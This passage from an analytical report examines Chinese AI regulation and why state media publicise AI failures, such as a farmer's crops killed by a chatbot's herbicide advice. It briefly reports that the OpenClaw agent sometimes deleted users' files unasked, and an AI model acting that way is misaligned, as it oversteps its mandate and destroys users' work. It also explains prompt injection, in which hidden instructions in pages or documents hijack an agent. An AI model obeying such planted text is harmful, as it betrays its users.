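Some companies have already set up ethics committees. UBTech, a Chinese robot maker that launched a lifelike humanoid for emotional companionship, told Southern Metropolis Daily that it had created one for AI and robot ethics and treated the Measures as its minimum standard. Such a committee can catch problems early, when a design is still easy to change. But it answers to a company that wants to sell robots, so its existence is weak evidence that the robot won't foster dependence.

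The agent rules concern software that carries out tasks with little supervision, not custom personas. Zhao's list of dangers includes stolen passwords, leaked company data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Those are mainly security problems, but agents could also make overreliance worse. Wu had to read the chatbot's plan, buy four products and load them into a drone, and at each step he or somebody else could have noticed the mistake. An agent that ordered the chemicals and programmed the flight would remove most of those chances. Requiring human approval would help only if the person approving the plan could judge it, and Wu could not.

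*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, extending it to agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance and had no penalties of their own.

### Content labels

The CAC has enforced labelling more visibly than any other part of AI regulation. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during the year, driven by the labelling rules and new requirements for particular sectors. Mills reports that the CAC penalised Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance tools for making videos and images, for labelling violations. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) covers a batch of cases that the CAC published on 15 September, which included one on AI labels but mostly concerned data and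 network security.

App stores now play a part in compliance too. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China. This is a company procedure, not a new rule, but Apple can enforce paperwork efficiently because developers need its App Store to reach iPhone users.

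Labels do little about the main cases of overreliance. Wu knew his spraying plan came from AI, and Hehe knew he was chatting with an AI. Labels are more useful when AI output is shared outside the conversation. If someone turns a chatbot's herbicide advice into a video, viewers may assume a farmer or technician wrote it unless it is labeled. But a label doesn't show whether the advice is right.

### A general AI law

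China has no comprehensive AI law and has regulated AI through separate rules for different technologies and uses. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the draft law and referred more generally to legislation for AI's healthy development. It is unclear whether or when a full draft will reach the legislature.

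Lawmakers have instead added AI to an existing law, the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 of the amended law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power while improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Law professor Zou Xuegeng writes in Guangming Daily that the amendment puts into statute a balance between development and security that earlier regulations had already adopted (translated in Cowhig, 2026). Article 20 sets a direction for government but doesn't require a chatbot to, for example, warn a farmer about a herbicide.

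The argument for separate rules is that agencies can write and revise them quickly. The CAC and its partner agencies took less than four months to turn the draft Measures into a final text, and they can revise an interim rule without waiting for the legislature. A general law would take longer and might be out of date sooner.

But a general-purpose chatbot can give advice in fields that different agencies supervise. The CAC supervises online services, the health commission medical care, and the agriculture ministry pesticides. When a chatbot recommends a herbicide, the CAC may see an ordinary answer with no banned content, while the agriculture ministry has no established role in supervising the chatbot. A general law could fix this by requiring extra checks whenever an AI gives advice in a field where mistakes are dangerous. The existing agencies could also agree on such a rule themselves,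 as five of them did for the Measures.

### Jobs and the pace of AI adoption

In its employment guidelines of 23 October, the State Council tells local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast AI is introduced in industries that employ many workers, according to Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*. He considers it new for a top policy-making body to call so clearly for slower adoption. The aim is to protect workers and allow time for retraining, so the guidelines don't address bad advice or emotional dependence. The State Council still strongly favours spreading AI, and asks schools and universities to expand urgently needed AI courses "at an exceptional pace".

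## Why does Beijing promote AI and publicise its failures at the same time?

The best explanation is that the Communist Party wants rapid adoption, expects it to cause social problems, and thinks it can contain them, but nobody has proved this. Officials have given reasons for the Measures, but they haven't explained why state media covered the farmer and the boy. There may also be no single plan behind the coverage. The provincial reporter who took up Wu's complaint could have done so because it was a good story, without any national policy.

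The table sets out four explanations and the evidence that would favour each one over the others.

| Explanation | Who holds it | What would favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The party wants to manage social strain early | Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment | Rules and warnings focus on problems that could cause unrest, such as job losses |
| The warnings are ordinary consumer protection | Officials and several scholars | Rules and warnings follow the size of the harm, even where the public is quiet |
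| The state wants more marriages and births | Some users of AI companions | Officials restrict adults' virtual partners more than other absorbing apps |
| Publicity moves the blame to users and companies | Nobody in particular; it is an inference from the coverage | State media never trace a failure to the government's own push for AI |

### Managing social strain

In the October coverage, Singer said the party accepts that social problems will grow with the technology. He had made this argument at greater length in an earlier essay on how AI Plus could backfire. He wrote that the policy could fall short because money runs out, local governments duplicate each other's projects or the technology hits unexpected limits. He also wrote that it could succeed so well that disruption arrives faster than even an adaptable authoritarian state can handle.

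His main example of the second danger is graduate employment. A student who enters university at 18 may find their whole field transformed by 22. If jobs for graduates of good universities disappear, the party faces a threat to social stability, and faster AI adoption brings that threat sooner.

There is good evidence that officials foresaw some of these problems. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body named "addiction and dependence" on human-like AI products as a risk in its AI safety framework (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*), almost a year before People's Daily wrote about Hehe. AI Plus itself calls for assessments of the risks to employment, and the State Council's October guidelines on jobs fit Singer's argument well.

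The newsletter ChinaTalk describes how this kind of management works. People complain, state media amplify some complaints, courts publicise selected rulings, and regulators write rules. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* gives the example of drivers who feared losing work to autonomous vehicles. Xinhua at first compared opponents of automation to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. As the frustration persisted, state outlets began to treat it as a legitimate problem for the government.

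Coverage of AI companions changed in a similar way. State media had described the wider business of virtual people as entering a "golden period" and presented companions as a possible help in caring for the elderly. After Shanghai regulators took action against the companion app Zhumengdao over sexualised content, coverage turned to protecting children, and the Measures followed. If ChinaTalk is right, publicity about a failure is one way the party finds out how much people care before it commits to a rule.

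The sesame case fits this explanation less well, because one farmer's loss doesn't threaten stability and no rule has followed it. Singer also concedes that problems with AI companions may emerge whatever the state does to promote the technology. Free consumer apps reached Wu and Hehe without help from a government plan.

Those cases could therefore multiply even if AI Plus fails. When the State Council announced the policy, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicted that it would miss its targets. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and Singer thought that hospitals and factories would need years of investment to make AI work reliably. A farmer can use AI on a phone without that investment.

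Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between promotion and control moves in cycles, depending on how strong China's leaders think their technology and economy are. If they are right, a severe downturn should bring fewer new restrictions on AI companies.

### Consumer protection

A simpler explanation is that Chinese regulators restrict products they consider harmful, and AI companions are the latest. China already limits how long minors can play video games and bars them from using phones at school. Singer and Sheehan report that China's 2023 rules on generative AI included a vague call to combat addiction, but that no details or enforcement followed.

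American cases gave regulators a more specific reason to act. The lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the app Character.ai often comes up in Chinese policy discussions. In *‘I still miss him’*, an Associated Press report by Fu Ting (2026), Yolanda Ma, a fellow at a British non-profit, gave such suicides as an example of what China's paternalistic regulations try to prevent. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, also thought the American cases gave Beijing a strong incentive to tighten the rules.

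This explains the Measures without any hidden motive, but it explains policy as a whole less convincingly. Wrong advice about pesticides or medicines can do serious harm, yet the Measures don't cover it. Regulators also have a competing aim. Singer and Sheehan write that regulators had been making compliance easier for three years to avoid damaging China's competitiveness in AI.

The consumer protection and early management explanations overlap, since a government may protect children both for their own sake and because angry parents are a political problem. A serious harm that is unlikely to cause political trouble would help separate the two. Bad pesticide advice may be such a harm, and the lack of a public warning from the agriculture ministry is evidence against the consumer protection explanation, but only slight evidence, because a ministry might reasonably want more than one ruined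 field before acting.

### Marriage and births

Some users suspect that the government took away their AI partners so that they would have children. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu Ting that the authorities ban an app if it keeps women too absorbed to have babies. Song herself wasn't very attached to AI and didn't want children. Li Linlin, 24, was more attached, and had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She said it felt as if their parents had forced them to separate.

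The suspicion that the Measures are meant to push single women into marriage has some basis. The government encourages people to have more children, and the Measures forbid companies from making it a goal to replace social contact. But they ban virtual partners only for people under 18, who are too young to marry in China. Companies themselves chose to withdraw personas from adults as well. A government that wanted to push single women into marriage could have written a much stronger rule.

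Semafor reports a related idea from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. He thinks the authorities see AI companions as a "time sink" for young people who "should be engineering the future". This fits the older limits on video games and would apply to men as much as women. Neither idea explains why CCTV would warn people about herbicides.

Officials haven't given the birth rate as a reason for the Measures, and they might not admit it if it were one. Later rules would be better evidence. If regulators restricted romantic AI companions for adults but left equally absorbing games and tutoring apps alone, the suspicion that the birth rate was a reason would look much stronger.

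### Moving the blame

State media often end stories about AI failures with advice for users. CCTV told viewers to check AI advice repeatedly. The People's Daily report on Hehe included his father's conclusion that he was partly at fault. When characters in AI dramas looked alike, the platform told creators to check their own work. None of this coverage addressed whether the government was promoting AI too fast, so adoption could continue while individuals and companies took the criticism.

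Foreign coverage is a reason to doubt that this was the purpose. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops* put Wu's failure to verify the advice among its main points, and *Chinese farmer trusted AI advice successfuly for a year* also stressed that he hadn't consulted an expert. Neither outlet had any reason to protect AI Plus, and the need to check advice before spraying is an obvious lesson to draw from a dead field.

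Chinese institutions also often use cases to teach the public. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ChinaTalk that police, prosecutors and courts are supposed to look for the "educational value" of a case and tell the public about it. CCTV's use of Wu's case as a public warning looks similar.

A better test would be a failure that officials helped to cause. State-backed media praised the spread of DeepSeek's model to hundreds of hospitals, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), while medical researchers linked to Tsinghua University questioned whether the rollout was too hasty. If a hospital adopted AI under official pressure, the system harmed a patient, and People's Daily reported both the pressure and the harm, that would be strong evidence against the blame explanation.

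### What Chinese media can criticise

Censorship limits what anyone can infer from the published cases. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

Yet in August People's Daily itself pointed out that AI micro-dramas drew far fewer viewers than dramas with human actors. Whether criticism is allowed may therefore depend on who makes it as well as on the subject. What is allowed may also have changed in the two months after Wang wrote. Wang adds that complaints about scams and job losses can appear, especially when the writer frames them as part of responsible governance.

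Criticising state surveillance is much riskier. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, objected in 2019 to facial recognition in Beijing's subway. She later warned that a proposed national online ID system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

Chinese authorities have handled self-driving accidents inconsistently. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that crashes drew wide attention online, but censors removed the posts. Semafor's *China dials back robocar ambitions after deadly crash* (2025) reports that news of a fatal high-speed crash in March 2025 got past the censors and spread widely. Regulators then became more cautious and allowed only two companies to offer cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and only in restricted areas. In December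 2025, Caixin Global's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) covered an accident that injured two people in Zhuzhou.

Adoption slowed after the March crash, which is evidence against the idea that publicity only protects adoption. The slowdown also suggests why a carmaker or a local government with money in the industry might prefer silence. Wu's story was safer to report because it involved one man's decision about his own field, and the original report didn't name the chatbot.

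State outlets are less tolerant of general criticism of China's AI than of reports of individual mishaps. In October, for example, they rejected the claim that China's AI had "gone astray". But China Media Project, which monitors the Chinese press, found that state media had also told AI's enthusiasts to tone down their promises. On 5 November, six days after its cheerful article on parenting robots, China Daily published *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026). It opens with Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old woman who lost her temper when someone bumped into her on the subway but didn't call a friend or message her boyfriend.

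This makes the blame explanation hard to test. If censors remove stories that criticise government policy, the surviving stories will mostly criticise users and companies, even if every editor chose them in good faith.

### Doubts among Chinese experts

Many senior Chinese experts have publicly questioned the speed of AI deployment. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects their statements. One of these sceptics, Sun Weimin, is chief engineer of the CAC, the regulator that wrote the Measures. He said that large AI models were overhyped and still had a "significant gap" to close before they could serve as real tools of production.

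Others worry about waste:

- Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against "blindly rushing" into AI. He saw no need for every province to build the same things, and feared overcapacity and bad debts.
- Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, said that people exaggerate isolated successes and then promise too much.
- Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, pointed out that heavy investment in AI hadn't yet made the whole economy more productive.

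At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that local officials always proposed the same few projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing them.

Daniel Fu describes these experts as worried about overreliance on AI, but most of them mean an economy that depends too much on one technology, which is a different problem from a farmer trusting a chatbot. The two could be connected, since an official under pressure to adopt AI may install a system before anyone has tested it properly. The warnings about excessive dependence in finance and education are closer to the subject of the Measures.

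Officials may themselves rely heavily on chatbots. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by late 2025 DeepSeek was producing over four-fifths of their speeches and meeting summaries. Much of this writing restates approved phrases, so errors may do little damage. But people who write with chatbots every day may be less able to notice when others trust AI too much.

These doubts give Singer's explanation limited support. They show that warnings reached the leadership from inside the system and that well-placed people can criticise how China deploys AI without opposing the policy, but they do little to explain why a television station covers a ruined field.

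### Does trust make overreliance more likely?

Chinese people have much more favourable views of AI than Americans do. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China’s Last Bus*, cites two sources. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. The other source is a 2025 report by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG:

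| Answer | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% |
| Intentionally use AI | 88% | 48% |

The first row comes from The New York Times and the other two from Qian. On nearly the same question, the Chinese figures in the two sources differ by at least 16 percentage points, so the numbers depend heavily on the wording and on who answered. The 88 percent can't apply to the whole country, because CNNIC put the share of the population using generative AI at 36.5 percent in mid-2025. The KPMG question covered all kinds of AI, which explains some of the gap, but the sample probably included few people like Wu.

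People can have high trust in AI without over-relying on it. Someone can believe that AI does more good than harm and still check every herbicide it recommends. The survey question about trusting AI's output is more relevant, but it measures willingness rather than behaviour.

As a rough illustration, if people accepted wrong answers in proportion to their stated trust, a Chinese user would accept about 1.4 times as many as an American who asked the same questions. The difference in use is larger. AI use is about 1.8 times as common in China, so China would have more cases per person even if Chinese and American users were equally careful.

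A direct comparison would give people in China and the United States the same chatbot answers, with planted errors, and count how many errors each group caught. The trial with doctors in Pakistan used this method in one country. Until someone repeats it in both China and the United States, the polls are weak evidence that Chinese users are more credulous.

Trust in the state may matter more than trust in the technology. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable giving their children AI toys and educational tools because they believed the government wouldn't permit the models to produce anything harmful. The Measures would protect children in the apps they cover, but if many parents think this way, the rules might also make them less watchful about ordinary chatbots, where the protection is uncertain. Whatever its motive, publicity about AI failures would help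 correct that belief.

Officials seem similarly confident in their own control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. These measures are of little use against bad advice that a user follows in private.

### Fear of falling behind

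Some of the apparent enthusiasm for AI is probably fear. Qian traces this fear to the 1990s, when China exposed its state enterprises to market competition. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Half of the 300,000 industrial workers in one district of Shenyang, in the north-east, were laid off, while the Pearl River Delta in the south boomed. In Qian's reading, people learned that they couldn't stop this kind of change and had to adapt before it left them behind.

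Surveys of young people support this reading. According to ChinaTalk, People's Daily reported in 2025 that about 72 percent of the young people it surveyed were concerned about good jobs and the effects of AI. In a Tencent survey, nearly 80 percent of respondents feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. People with these fears can still tell pollsters that AI does more good than harm.

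In May 2026, ten professionals in their twenties gathered in a living room on the edge of Hangzhou to learn how to build websites and apps with AI. They first had to get around the block that keeps Chinese users off OpenAI's services. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes the evening and says such gatherings have become common. It links them to high rents and youth unemployment of 18.9 percent.

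OpenClaw, an AI agent that can organise email and book travel, became so popular that programmers earned money going door to door to install it. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Semafor that the craze was "closer to grassroots career panic" than to enthusiasm.

Fear could lead people to rely too much on AI even when they doubt its results. An office worker who expects to lose out to faster colleagues may hand over more work to AI and check less of it. But anxious users can also learn from mistakes. The OpenClaw craze faded after people found that the agent sometimes deleted files without being asked.

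This explanation fits office workers and students better than the people in the August stories, because Wu was 67, Hehe was 10, and neither was competing for a job.
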